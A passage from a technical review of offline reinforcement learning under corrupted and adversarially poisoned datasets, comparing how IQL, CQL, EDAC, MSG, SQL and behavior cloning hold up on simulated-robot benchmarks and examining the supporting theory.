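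A fairer ranking would measure how much each component must be corrupted to halve an algorithm's clean score. For a practical application, the corruption scales could instead match the errors found in the log. If a robot has accurate motors and a poor position sensor, the errors in its log will be mostly in the states, even if its algorithm is more sensitive to false rewards.

### Larger errors and higher corruption rates

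Yang and colleagues also doubled the corruption scale to 2 on the medium-replay data for Walker2d and Hopper. The scores for ε = 1 below are arithmetic averages over the same two robots:

| Algorithm | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| EDAC | 24.1 | 15.0 |
| MSG | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| CQL | 41.9 | 22.2 |
| SQL | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| IQL | 47.6 | 46.6 |

CQL loses almost half its score, mostly because of corrupted actions. EDAC's loss also comes from corrupted actions, nearly all of it on Hopper, where its score falls from 100.8 to 31.9. Its scores for the other three components were already close to zero, so they could not fall much further.

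IQL's average hardly changes, partly by luck. Its score with corrupted rewards drops from 67.5 to 59.1, while its score with corrupted states rises from 39.6 to 48.6. The rise comes entirely from Hopper, where the four seeds gave widely different results at ε = 1, so it does not show that larger state errors help.

A separate test on Walker2d varied the corruption rate from 0 to 0.5. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to corrupted states, rewards or next states at a rate of 0.1, so both can fail even when 90 percent of the transitions in a log are correct.

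Xu and Chen provide exact numbers for IQL on HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states. They varied the rate and the scale separately, using three seeds:

| Corruption rate (ε = 1) | IQL score | Corruption scale (c = 0.3) | IQL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28.2 | 0.25 | 35.9 |
| 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| 0.4 | 18.2 | 1 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 2 | 17.6 |

The score declines gradually as the errors grow, with most of the decline occurring below one standard deviation. Raising ε from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score by 10.8 points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by another 3.4.

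Even small state errors remove IQL's advantage over behavior cloning (BC) on HalfCheetah. At ε = 0.25, IQL scores 35.9, about the same as BC's clean score of 35.8. At ε = 1, BC scores 33.4 in the 2023 benchmark, well above IQL. IQL scored 36.7 under next-state corruption at ε = 1, so state noise a quarter as large seems to do roughly as much harm.

Corrupting several components at once does not always do much more damage than corrupting one. When Xu and Chen corrupted states, actions and rewards together, IQL averaged 34.2 over the three robots, compared with 34.7 when they corrupted only states. This mixture did not include corrupted next states, which hurt IQL most on Hopper.

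In Yang and colleagues' mixed tests, which included corrupted next states, CQL nearly matched IQL, while EDAC and MSG still performed poorly. SQL worked reasonably well at a corruption rate of 0.1 per component but failed at 0.2.

### Later re-runs of the benchmark

Xu and Chen's experiments also serve as a check on part of the 2023 benchmark. They trained IQL on the same medium-replay datasets with the same kind of random state corruption:

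| Robot | Yang and colleagues | Xu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.4 ± 1.9 | 21.0 ± 3.0 |
| Walker2d | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 24.7 ± 7.1 |
| Hopper | 52.0 ± 16.6 | 58.4 ± 1.5 |
| Average (arithmetic) | 33.5 | 34.7 |

Xu and Chen's results agree with the benchmark's within the variation between seeds, which shows that the scores do not depend on a lucky choice of seeds. However, Xu and Chen built on the benchmark's code and kept its settings for IQL, so an error in the shared code would affect both sets of results.

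The other IQL scores have less support. In 2025, He and colleagues trained IQL on corrupted Hopper data to study how corruption changes the distribution of the policy's actions. They repeat the claim that IQL is vulnerable to next-state corruption but cite the 2023 paper for it, so this is not independent confirmation.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of CQL in *ADG*, a paper on repairing corrupted datasets. They trained CQL, IQL and other algorithms on clean medium-replay data, on data with random state noise, and on the noisy data after removing every corrupted sample. They corrupted whole trajectories instead of separate transitions, so their scores can't be used to check the CQL column of the 2023 benchmark.

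In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, removing the corrupted samples did not fully restore the algorithms' performance, especially when the dataset was small. They attribute the remaining loss to missing information about the sequence of events. Part of the damage therefore comes from losing the correct records, and an algorithm that ignored every false one would still perform worse than it would with the full, clean dataset.

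*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes IQL among its baselines, but it tests what happens when conditions change after training, so it cannot show whether an algorithm learns well from corrupted data.

Future re-runs may also have to use different data. *Minari* notes that the original D4RL datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains anymore, and it provides regenerated versions. If a new study got different scores on those versions, researchers would first have to rule out the change of dataset as the cause.

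### Random actions on OGBench

In a June 2026 test, Houssaini and colleagues replaced 20, 30 or 40 percent of the collected actions with uniformly random ones in two newer tasks. In one, a robot arm moves a cube, and in the other, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. Both tasks come from OGBench, a collection of maze and manipulation problems in which rewards are rare and much of the logged behavior is poor.

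DriftQL, the paper's own algorithm, had the highest success rate on the cube task at all three levels of action noise. In the maze, the older algorithm ReBRAC did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL did best at 40 percent. ReBRAC's policy is much simpler than the diffusion and flow models that DriftQL is meant to replace, so a more elaborate policy is not always an advantage when actions are noisy.

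The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the compared methods already did well with clean data. Without corruption, DriftQL averages 94 over five cube tasks, ReBRAC 91 and IQL 83. Over five large-maze tasks, they average 92, 81 and 53. Choosing such tasks makes a drop in performance easier to see, but it does not show how the methods would compare on harder tasks.

The log may be perfectly accurate, although Houssaini and colleagues call this "corrupted offline data". They write that they changed the rule for collecting the data, which suggests that the robot carried out the random actions. The noise also differs in size, since a uniformly random action can be far from the original one, while action corruption at ε = 1 shifts each component by at most one standard deviation. The OGBench results are therefore better evidence of how algorithms learn from erratic behavior than of how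 they respond to the false actions in the 2023 benchmark.

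## Whether adversarial corruption does more damage than random noise

Adversarial corruption does more damage than random noise on average, but not for every component. Yang and colleagues repeated their main medium-replay experiment with adversarial changes at the same rate (c = 0.3) and scale (ε = 1). In the table below, each arrow runs from the random result to the adversarial one. The component scores are averages over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and the degradation percentages come from the paper.

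| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 11.6 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 0.4% → 13.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 → 12.4 | 77.1 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 39.6 | 0.7 → 1.2 | 68.5% → 71.2% |
| MSG | 2.1 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 21.9 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 7.2 → −0.3 | 61.5% → 69.9% |
| CQL | 23.7 → 48.3 | 50.8 → 19.0 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 9.9 → 1.0 | 42.3% → 66.8% |
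| SQL | 3.3 → 6.1 | 64.1 → 31.3 | 42.6 → 59.6 | 25.0 → 10.7 | 45.0% → 57.5% |
| IQL | 33.5 → 34.4 | 63.3 → 31.0 | 59.1 → 57.8 | 18.6 → 9.3 | 31.2% → 46.0% |

IQL's overall average falls from 43.6 under random corruption to 33.1 under adversarial corruption. Corrupted actions account for about three-quarters of the drop and corrupted next states for most of the rest. EDAC's overall average barely changes, because gains of 24.4 points with corrupted rewards and 11.5 with corrupted states offset most of its 43.7-point loss with corrupted actions.

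BC's published average loss of 13.4 percent matches a calculation from its known clean scores. BC loses an average of 49 percent of its score with corrupted actions, 4.5 percent with corrupted states, and nothing with corrupted rewards or transitions. The paper gives SQL's average adversarial score as 25.8, but the twelve individual scores average 26.9.

### Corrupted actions

Adversarial action corruption is worse than random action corruption for all six algorithms. Part of the reason could be size, since adversarial changes can be larger than random ones at the same ε. The tests with doubled random noise help to separate size from direction. At ε = 2, random noise typically amounts to 1.15 standard deviations per component, which is more than any adversarial change at ε = 1. These are the average scores on Walker2d and Hopper with corrupted actions:

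| Algorithm | Random, ε = 1 | Random, ε = 2 | Adversarial, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 20.5 | 14.7 | 10.5 |
| EDAC | 92.0 | 54.7 | 33.8 |
| MSG | 31.5 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| CQL | 66.3 | 17.3 | 29.6 |
| SQL | 74.7 | 58.9 | 30.7 |
| IQL | 73.8 | 72.5 | 32.7 |

For every algorithm except CQL, the adversarial changes do more damage than the random noise even though they are smaller, so their direction must matter. IQL is the clearest case, because doubling the random noise barely changes its score.

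A likely reason is that random errors in the labels cancel out, while adversarial ones do not. IQL's policy in this benchmark outputs a single action and minimizes a weighted squared error, so it learns roughly the weighted average of the actions logged in similar states. Suppose the right action is 0.5. Random errors average to zero, so the labels still average 0.5. If the adversarial search lowers 30 percent of the labels by one standard deviation (0.6), to −0.1, the unweighted average becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.32. More data would reduce the effect of random errors but would not remove this shift.

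IQL's weights offer limited protection because the false records lead the critic to overrate the bad actions. Much of the damage to CQL and EDAC must also come through the critic, since these algorithms never copy logged actions. EDAC loses more points than IQL or SQL, perhaps partly because the attack uses another EDAC agent as its surrogate.

Under adversarial action corruption at ε = 2, the best of the six algorithms on Walker2d is EDAC, which scores only 9.2. Under random noise of the same scale, SQL scores 79.0, EDAC 77.5 and IQL 69.9.

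A later re-run by Xu and Chen also found that adversarial corruption did more damage than random noise. When they corrupted states, actions and rewards together, IQL averaged 34.2 with random changes and 13.8 with adversarial ones. When they corrupted only the states, the gap was smaller, with averages of 34.7 for random changes and 31.1 for adversarial ones. The corrupted actions are the most likely cause of the larger gap in the combined test, although Xu and Chen did not test actions alone.

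### Corrupted states and next states

Averaged over the three robots, no algorithm does worse with adversarial state corruption than with random state corruption. The difference is small for BC and IQL, but CQL's score doubles with adversarial corruption. CQL's result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also appears at ε = 2, where CQL averages 58.0 on Walker2d and Hopper with adversarial states and 20.9 with random ones.

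IQL's average score is nearly constant, but adversarial corruption has opposite effects on its scores for two robots. With adversarially corrupted states, it scores 11 points higher on HalfCheetah than with randomly corrupted ones, and 19 points lower on Hopper. Xu and Chen found the same pattern, with a gain of 9 points on HalfCheetah and a loss of 17 on Hopper. Neither paper explains why the robots differ.

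The attack on states may be weak because it optimizes the wrong objective. It searches for a state to which the surrogate critic assigns a low value, but a policy chooses between actions within a state. If the values of all actions fall by the same amount, the best action stays the same. The altered state may also be one that the robot never reaches in the simulator, so a wrong label there would matter little. Action corruption leaves the state intact, so it attaches the wrong label to a state that the policy is more likely to reach.

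Random noise may harm a critic more than adversarial corruption does because noise scatters the altered states in all directions around the real ones. The adversarial search tends to move similar states in similar directions, which could help a network fit the altered and unaltered records separately. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing the critic's errors on real states after each kind of corruption.

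Adversarial corruption of next states lowers their value, which directly affects the value target. It does more damage than random corruption to MSG, CQL, SQL and IQL. EDAC scores about as badly as a random policy under both kinds of corruption. IQL also scores very low on Hopper, at 1.3 under both, so its average drop of 9.3 points from random to adversarial corruption comes entirely from the other two robots.

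### Reversed rewards

Adversarial corruption of rewards often does less damage than random corruption. EDAC, MSG and SQL score higher when the experimenters reverse 30 percent of the rewards than when they replace them with random numbers. IQL scores about the same under both, and only CQL scores clearly lower with reversed rewards. Most of CQL's loss comes from HalfCheetah, where it scores close to zero under all four kinds of adversarial corruption.

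The average rewards worked out earlier explain part of this pattern: 0.7r after random replacement, and 0.4r (ε = 1) or 0.1r (ε = 2) after reversal. The best policy stays the best in each case, but the remaining signal stands out from the errors more clearly in some cases than in others. The next table uses a true reward of 3.2, the average per step for an expert on Hopper, and adds IQL's average score on Walker2d and Hopper with corrupted rewards:

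| Reward corruption | Average reward | Standard deviation | Average ÷ standard deviation | IQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, ε = 1 | 1.28 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 65.4 |
| Random, ε = 1 | 2.24 | 9.6 | 0.23 | 67.5 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 2.24 | 19.0 | 0.12 | 59.1 |
| Reversed, ε = 2 | 0.32 | 4.4 | 0.07 | 23.8 |

At ε = 1, reversal leaves a clearer signal than random replacement does. At ε = 2, reversal leaves a less clear signal than random replacement, and IQL's score on Walker2d falls from 73.5 to 22.9. The ratio in the fourth column drops by a factor of six between the two reversal tests, so a critic would need about 36 times as many similar transitions to estimate the average reward with the same relative accuracy.

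This explanation is an inference that Yang and colleagues do not report. It assumes that the experimenters choose which transitions to corrupt without regard to their rewards, that the log contains many similar transitions, and that the critic learns their average. It also assumes that an algorithm behaves the same when all rewards shrink by the same factor, which is not true of IQL. IQL weights each logged action by exp(βA), where β is 3 in this benchmark and A is the action's advantage, the amount by which its estimated value exceeds that of the state. An action with an advantage of 1 gets about 20 times the weight of an action with an advantage of 0, but only 1.35 times if its advantage shrinks to 0.1.

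With rewards at a tenth of their size, IQL would therefore behave much like plain imitation. Its scores are consistent with this, as it gets 22.9 on Walker2d, close to BC's 16.0 ± 7.4, and 24.7 on Hopper, close to BC's 19.5. The published results cannot separate the effect of weaker rewards from that of noisier ones, but training IQL on clean data with every reward multiplied by 0.1 would.

Choosing which rewards to corrupt can do much more damage than corrupting them at random. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) trained IQL on Walker2d medium-replay data. IQL scored 80.2 on clean data and 78.7 after they reversed a random 30 percent of the rewards. An attack that chose which rewards to change, with the same total amount of change, lowered the score to 31.9. Reversing all the rewards, which makes the worst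 policy look best, lowered it to −0.2.

Two of their CQL results show the limits of the average-reward argument. On Hopper medium-replay, reversing a random 30 percent of the rewards lowered CQL's score from 85.2 to 25.1, although the right policy was still the best one under the average reward. On Walker2d medium, reversing every reward lowered its score only from 81.8 to 67.7. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports similar robustness on many benchmark datasets and attributes it to pessimism combined with limited data. A pessimistic agent has an incentive to stay close to the logged behavior, so it can perform well even when the rewards are wrong.

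### Stronger attacks

Yang and colleagues write that every algorithm's performance drops further under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. This is true on average, but adversarial corruption of states or rewards is often no more harmful than random corruption. Even the action attack is not a worst case, because it alters randomly chosen transitions one at a time.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the worst case over every dataset that an attacker could produce by changing at most r transitions. The benchmark tests only one such dataset per random seed. The most harmful one would do at least as much damage, so a good score under the benchmark's attacks does not guarantee safety against a better attacker.

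More recent results suggest that adversarial corruption can do much more damage than random noise. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) compared random noise with three increasingly targeted attacks on Walker2d. In the most damaging setting, CQL's return fell from 3,718 on clean data to 3,152 with random noise and 2,129 with directed changes to randomly chosen records. Two attacks that also selected which records to change reduced it to 929 and 681. The benchmark's attacks most resemble the directed changes to randomly chosen records.

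In the same setting, IQL lost 33 percent of its return under the strongest attack, compared with 82 percent for CQL. This fits the benchmark, where IQL was also relatively tolerant, but IQL's clean return was only 1,779, less than half of CQL's, so it may not have been well trained. The attacks also don't rank as consistently as claimed in the paper. In one CQL setting, the attack ranked strongest left a return of 924, higher than the 859 left by the attack ranked second.

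Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) report larger effects in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack selects short sequences instead of single transitions. Changing 1 percent of the data by no more than 5 percent of the original magnitude reduced returns by an average of 83 percent across four algorithms and four tasks. A version that used features from a trained agent increased the drop to 90 percent. Under the weaker version, BC's returns fell by 86 to 89 percent on the three simulated robots, so not having a critic did not protect it.

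The BC result is surprising and needs independent replication. In the 2023 benchmark, adversarially changing 30 percent of the actions by up to one standard deviation per component reduced BC's score by only about half. The focus on sequences does not seem to account for the difference. When Zhou and colleagues attacked CQL on Walker2d, its return fell by 85 percent when they altered consecutive steps and by 83 percent when they altered separate steps within the same sequences.

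## Why implicit Q-learning tolerates corrupted data

IQL had the best average score of the six algorithms under both random and adversarial corruption. Yang and colleagues mainly credit its use of supervised learning on logged actions to train the policy. They support this with an ablation, which removes parts of the algorithm one at a time, and a theorem that bounds the damage from corruption. There is good evidence for the role of the policy step but much less for the role of the critic, and two of the benchmark's results show how much the critic matters.

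### The three losses

IQL trains a network for Q, a network for V and a policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* gives each its own loss, which training minimizes on average over the log:

- Q: (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²
- V: w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below
- Policy: −exp(βA) · log π(a|s), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error. If similar transitions have different value targets, Q settles near their average.

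The loss for V is a lopsided squared error, and the value that minimizes it is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5, errors above and below V count equally, and V(s) is the average value of the logged actions. Yang and colleagues use τ = 0.7, which favors the better actions. If a log contains two equally common actions in some state, worth 4 and 10, V is 7 at τ = 0.5 and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 at τ = 0.7. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 10, the value of the best logged action. IQL can therefore estimate the value of a better policy without evaluating the critic on actions that aren't in the log.

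IQL keeps Q and V separate because a high target can come from a lucky next state instead of a good action. The separation also limits the harm from a false next state. In the four-state example, going forward from B has a correct target of 8.1. If one in ten records of that step falsely lists D as the next state, the false records have a target of 9, and the squared loss averages the targets to 8.19. An expectile loss with τ = 0.7, applied directly to these targets, would give 8.29, about twice the error.

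IQL trains Q and V without using the policy. In CQL, EDAC and MSG, the policy chooses the next action used in the value target, so if it picks an action whose value is overestimated, the error carries into the critic's training. IQL avoids this feedback because its value target uses V(s'), which is trained only on logged actions.

### What a wrong advantage does to the policy

With β = 3, overestimating an action's advantage A by 0.5 multiplies its weight by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and underestimating A by 0.5 divides the weight by the same factor. The original implementation caps the weight at 100, and the weight reaches this cap when A is about 1.54.

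Suppose the log for some state contains the motor commands 0.2 and 0.6 equally often, and both are equally good. A policy that outputs a single action learns their weighted average, which is 0.4. If the critic overrates 0.6 by 0.5, and 0.6 therefore gets 4.5 times the weight of 0.2, the average moves to (0.2 + 4.5 × 0.6) / 5.5, or about 0.53. The average can't exceed 0.6, however large the error.

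Weighted imitation cannot give weight to an action that is absent from the data, however highly the critic rates it. A policy trained only to maximize the critic's estimate has no such limit. If the critic overrates a command of 1.0, which never appears in the log, training can push the policy to choose it.

This protection can fail in two ways. Averaging can produce an action between the logged ones, such as 0.4 here, which may be worse than either. The log may also contain false actions, and if the critic overestimates the value of one, the policy copies it with extra weight.

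### The ablation

Yang and colleagues tested four versions of IQL on Hopper and Walker2d with mixed random corruption, at a scale of 1 and a rate of 0.1 per element.

| Version | How it learns values | How it learns the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IQL | Expectile, τ = 0.7 | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
| Lower expectile | Expectile, τ = 0.5 | Weighted imitation | Worse than standard IQL |
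| No expectile | Q only, with target r + γQ(s', π(s')) | Weighted imitation | Worse than standard IQL |
| Critic gradient | Expectile | Maximizes Q(s, π(s)) | Near zero, far below BC |

Removing expectile regression lowers performance somewhat, but replacing weighted imitation makes the policy fail. Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL's robustness comes mainly from supervised policy learning.

The ablation shows that maximizing IQL's critic is unsafe on this data, but it doesn't show that corruption is the reason. A policy that maximizes the critic's estimates will favor overestimated actions even on clean data. SAC, which also has no constraint keeping its policy close to the logged data, failed almost completely on clean Hopper data. The critic-gradient version might score near zero on clean data too, but Yang and colleagues report the comparison only under corruption.

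Another useful test would keep the critic gradient but penalize the policy for moving away from the logged actions, as the offline algorithm TD3+BC does. If this version performed well on corrupted data, the benefit would come from staying close to the data in general, and weighted imitation would be only one way to do that.

The version without an expectile is also hard to interpret because it changes several things. Its value target depends on the policy's own action, so the policy and critic again depend on each other. Its weights, exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))), leave out the factor β = 3. Lowering τ to 0.5 is a cleaner test of the expectile because it changes only one number.

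### A bound on the damage

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 3 compares the policy that IQL learns from a corrupted log with the one it would learn from clean data. It bounds the loss in expected return by the sum of two terms:

- Imitation error: √(2M) · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂)
- Corruption error: 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

R_max is the largest possible reward and N is the number of transitions. e₁ and e₂ measure the policy network's error in fitting its imitation target on clean and corrupted data, and they typically shrink as the log grows. M measures coverage. For both the clean and the corrupted data, no state-action pair may be more than M times as common under the policy that IQL tries to imitate as it is in the log.

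The total corruption ζ is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζᵢ' over all transitions. ζᵢ limits how much a false reward or next state can change the value target. For false states and actions, ζᵢ' limits the ratio between an action's probability in the corrupted log and its probability under the original controller. If the controller goes back from B in 1 percent of cases, but corruption raises this to 10 percent in the log, the ratio is 10, which adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to ζ.

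The theorem sets β = 1 and assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function. With those values fixed, IQL's imitation target is the logged behavior, reweighted by exp(A). Corruption changes this target in two ways, by altering how often each action appears and by altering its advantage. The proof turns that change into a loss of return:

1. The performance difference lemma, a standard result, expresses the gap between two policies' returns through the advantages of their actions. Since no value exceeds R_max / (1 − γ), the gap is at most R_max / (1 − γ)² times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities.
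2. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This step is the source of the square root in the corruption error.
3. The coverage assumption replaces the average over states the policy would visit with an average over the log, at the cost of a factor M.
4. At transition i, the ratio between the corrupted and clean imitation targets is at most ζᵢ'² · exp(2ζᵢ). Taking the logarithm turns this into a sum, and adding it up over the log gives the bound in terms of ζ.

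Weighted imitation (step 4) makes the imitation target change gradually, because a small change in an advantage changes an action's weight by only a small factor. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can switch actions after a tiny change in those estimates, which makes the ratio between its old and new action probabilities unbounded.

### Where the bound stops applying

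The assumption about the value function removes the hardest part of the problem, because in the experiments IQL has to learn its values from the corrupted data. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption in an appendix, but their argument relies on unlimited data, value targets whose errors average zero, and the Huber loss, which gives large errors less influence than a squared loss does. Plain IQL uses a squared loss. Adversarial next-state corruption is also designed to push the targets down, so its errors don't average zero.

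The theorem covers the policy only when the values are correct, so it cannot explain why IQL's critic would tolerate corrupted rewards or fail under corrupted next states.

The bound also guarantees a vanishing corruption error only if ζ grows more slowly than N. Yang and colleagues call this condition mild, but they corrupt a fixed 30 percent of the transitions in their experiments, so a dataset ten times as large has ten times as much corruption and ζ/N stays the same.

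The constants also limit the bound's usefulness. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the corruption error is 20,000 · R_max · √(ζ/N), while the largest possible value is 100 · R_max. The bound is below that value only if ζ/N is under 0.000025. If each altered transition adds 1 to ζ, the Hopper log of 402,000 transitions can contain only about 10 altered ones before the bound exceeds the largest possible value. The experiments alter 120,600, which makes the bound about 110 times that value.

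The bound is even looser for next-state corruption because the definition of ζᵢ allows every possible value function, including one that assigns 0 to the true next state and the maximum to the altered one. In a deterministic simulator, any change to s', however small, therefore counts as the largest possible error. With R_max = 1, each altered next state adds about 200 to ζ, whether the noise is a hundredth of a standard deviation or a full one.

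The definitions of ζᵢ' and M also fail when applied literally to continuous states and actions. A real-valued state normally appears only once in a log, so the action recorded there gets a probability of 1 and every other action gets 0. The ratio is then infinite even without corruption. The theorem makes sense for problems with a limited number of states and actions, or after some smoothing, but it doesn't predict scores on simulated robots.

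### What an attacker can force on any algorithm

Research on simpler models shows more clearly how much robustness is possible. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. An attacker can inspect the log and replace a share c of the transitions with anything.

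They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times c · d · H for an episode of H steps, even if the attacker changes only rewards. If a log covers 100 state-action pairs, the rarest pair makes up at most 1 percent of it, so an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the log can falsify at least a tenth of that pair's records. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can raise the pair's average reward by 0.1. The algorithm cannot distinguish this increase from a real one, and more data with the same share of corruption doesn't help.

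The bound implies that robustness is impossible in the worst case once the number of features d reaches about 1/c, where c is the corruption rate. At the benchmark's rate of 0.3, four features are enough, ignoring constants. IQL does far better than this worst case on the robots, partly because the experimenters choose at random which transitions to corrupt. Random corruption leaves about 70 percent of the records intact in every well-covered part of the log, whereas an attacker could concentrate on the rarest records.

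Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to the limit by fitting the critic with robust regression, a method designed to withstand a share of false samples. The algorithm doesn't need c as an input if the log covers everything well, but with partial coverage it needs c to set the level of pessimism, and its loss grows with √c. A further theorem shows that, without full coverage, no algorithm that becomes optimal on clean logs can also be robust to an unknown amount of corruption.

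Their proof uses a choice between two actions. In one version of it, 10 percent of the log records the first action, always with a reward of 1, and the rest records the second action, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is accurate, the first action is better. If an attacker changed 10 percent of the log, the first action may really pay 0. Applying IQL's weights to this example shows how it behaves:

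| Policy | Chance of choosing the first action | Loss if the log is accurate | Loss if the log is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always the highest estimate | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Weighted imitation loses a third as much performance as the greedy policy when the log is corrupted, but it performs worse than the greedy policy when the log is accurate. It shifts only partway toward the actions with the highest estimated values, whether or not the rewards behind those estimates are false, and β determines how far.

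Yang and colleagues note that their theorem and Zhang and colleagues' work both give an error proportional to √c. This match holds only if each altered transition adds at most 1 to ζ, and a false next state can easily add more. The guarantees also differ because Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has to learn its values from the corrupted log, while Theorem 3 takes the values as given.

A better rate than the square root is possible. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) presents an algorithm that gives uncertain samples less weight. Its error grows in proportion to the total corruption divided by the number of episodes. If that ratio is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which is ten times as large before constants. In linear problems, the algorithm's rate matches the known lower bound. Unlike IQL, the algorithm has to know the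 total corruption in advance.

A more recent result complicates the case against training a policy from a critic. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies linear problems with more features than samples, where only a few features matter and an attacker may alter a fixed share of whole trajectories. Its error bound depends on the number of relevant features instead of the total, which makes the bound about 32 times smaller when 10 of 10,000 features matter.

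Tran and colleagues find that the usual method, which subtracts a penalty from the value of each state-action pair, can lose its guarantee in this setting because the penalties become too large. An actor-critic algorithm keeps its guarantee if its critic is fitted with robust regression. The most accurate estimator is too slow to compute in general, and the faster one has a weaker guarantee.

EDAC and MSG are also actor-critic algorithms, and both do badly in the benchmark. The linear result suggests that their weakness need not come from learning a policy through a critic. A critic that tolerates corrupted samples might make the approach work, although no theorem here covers deep networks.

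### Two results that weighted imitation does not explain

Weighted imitation does not seem to be enough to explain IQL's robustness, because SQL, which Yang and colleagues place in the same family, does much worse when states are corrupted. With random state corruption, SQL averages 3.3 on the medium-replay data, while IQL averages 33.5. SQL also does much worse than IQL with adversarial state corruption and on the medium-expert data, so the gap is unlikely to be due to an unlucky set of seeds.

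The result is surprising because Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, present SQL as more robust than IQL on noisy data. They attribute this to sparsity in how SQL learns values, which leaves some samples out of the calculation. But noisy data can mean accurate records of poor actions, and an algorithm that ignores those actions may still fail when the recorded states are false. Sparsity might even hurt in that case, if errors in the critic lead it to drop the correct samples and keep the false ones, though neither paper tests this.

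SQL's averages are at least as high as IQL's with randomly corrupted actions and next states. IQL's large lead appears when states are corrupted. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they learn values, which suggests that the critic causes the gap, though using a single-action policy for IQL may have widened it.

SQL's scores don't contradict the ablation. IQL failed without weighted imitation, so it needs that component or something similar. SQL also uses weighted imitation but fails, so the component isn't enough on its own.

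IQL's own result on Hopper is harder to reconcile with the theory. With randomly corrupted next states, it scores 1.3, while BC scores 19.5. Next-state corruption leaves every logged state and action intact, so both algorithms imitate the same true actions and differ only in how they weight them. The critic's weights therefore produce a worse policy than equal weights. The original IQL paper reports 94.7 on the clean version of this dataset, so the corruption removes nearly all of IQL's performance.

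Weights alone can do this. Suppose 80 percent of the logged actions in some state keep the robot upright and 20 percent make it fall. BC gives the bad action a probability of 20 percent. If the critic overrates the bad action so that its advantage is 1.5 while the good one's is 0, the bad action gets about 90 times the weight, and its probability rises to 96 percent, even though the policy still chooses only between actions that the controller took.

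False next states can cause errors of this kind because they produce extreme value targets. IQL also takes the lower of two Q estimates, which usually helps but makes this problem worse. How much a bad critic can harm the policy depends on which actions the dataset contains. The medium-expert data has fewer bad actions that could be given too much weight, which would explain why IQL tolerates false next states much better there.

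## Corrupted next states and heavy-tailed value targets

IQL scores below plain imitation on Hopper when the next states are corrupted. Yang and colleagues attribute its weakness to the heavy-tailed distribution of its value targets, meaning that most targets are reasonable but a few are extremely far off.

### How a false next state affects earlier states

IQL computes the target r + γV(s') by evaluating V at the recorded next state. When transitions are stored separately, an altered next state has no training target of its own, so the critic extrapolates its value from other states, and the estimate can fall outside the range of possible returns.

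Suppose that in the four-state example, with γ = 0.9, 30 percent of the records of the step from B to C list an altered state X instead of C, and the critic values X at −90. The false records have a target of 0.9 × (−90) = −81, and the correct ones 8.1. A squared loss averages them to −18.63. The target for the step from A to B then becomes −16.8 instead of 7.29, even if every record of that step is correct.

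Errors from successive steps also add up. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99, if false next states lower every target along a long trajectory by 1, the total error approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that this accumulation makes some algorithms' scores fall sharply partway through training on corrupted data.

The damage comes from uneven errors, because an equal shift in Q(s, a) and V(s) cancels out in the advantage.

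State corruption is much less likely to produce extreme targets, because it leaves the next state intact.

### Measuring the tails

Yang and colleagues measure heavy tails by kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of the deviations from the mean with their square:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is. Kurtosis is very sensitive to rare, distant values because it uses the fourth power of each value's deviation from the mean. Suppose 95 percent of targets come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 percent from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The average squared deviation is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. The average fourth power is 3 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10,000) = 1,502.85. Dividing this by 5.95² gives a kurtosis of about 42.

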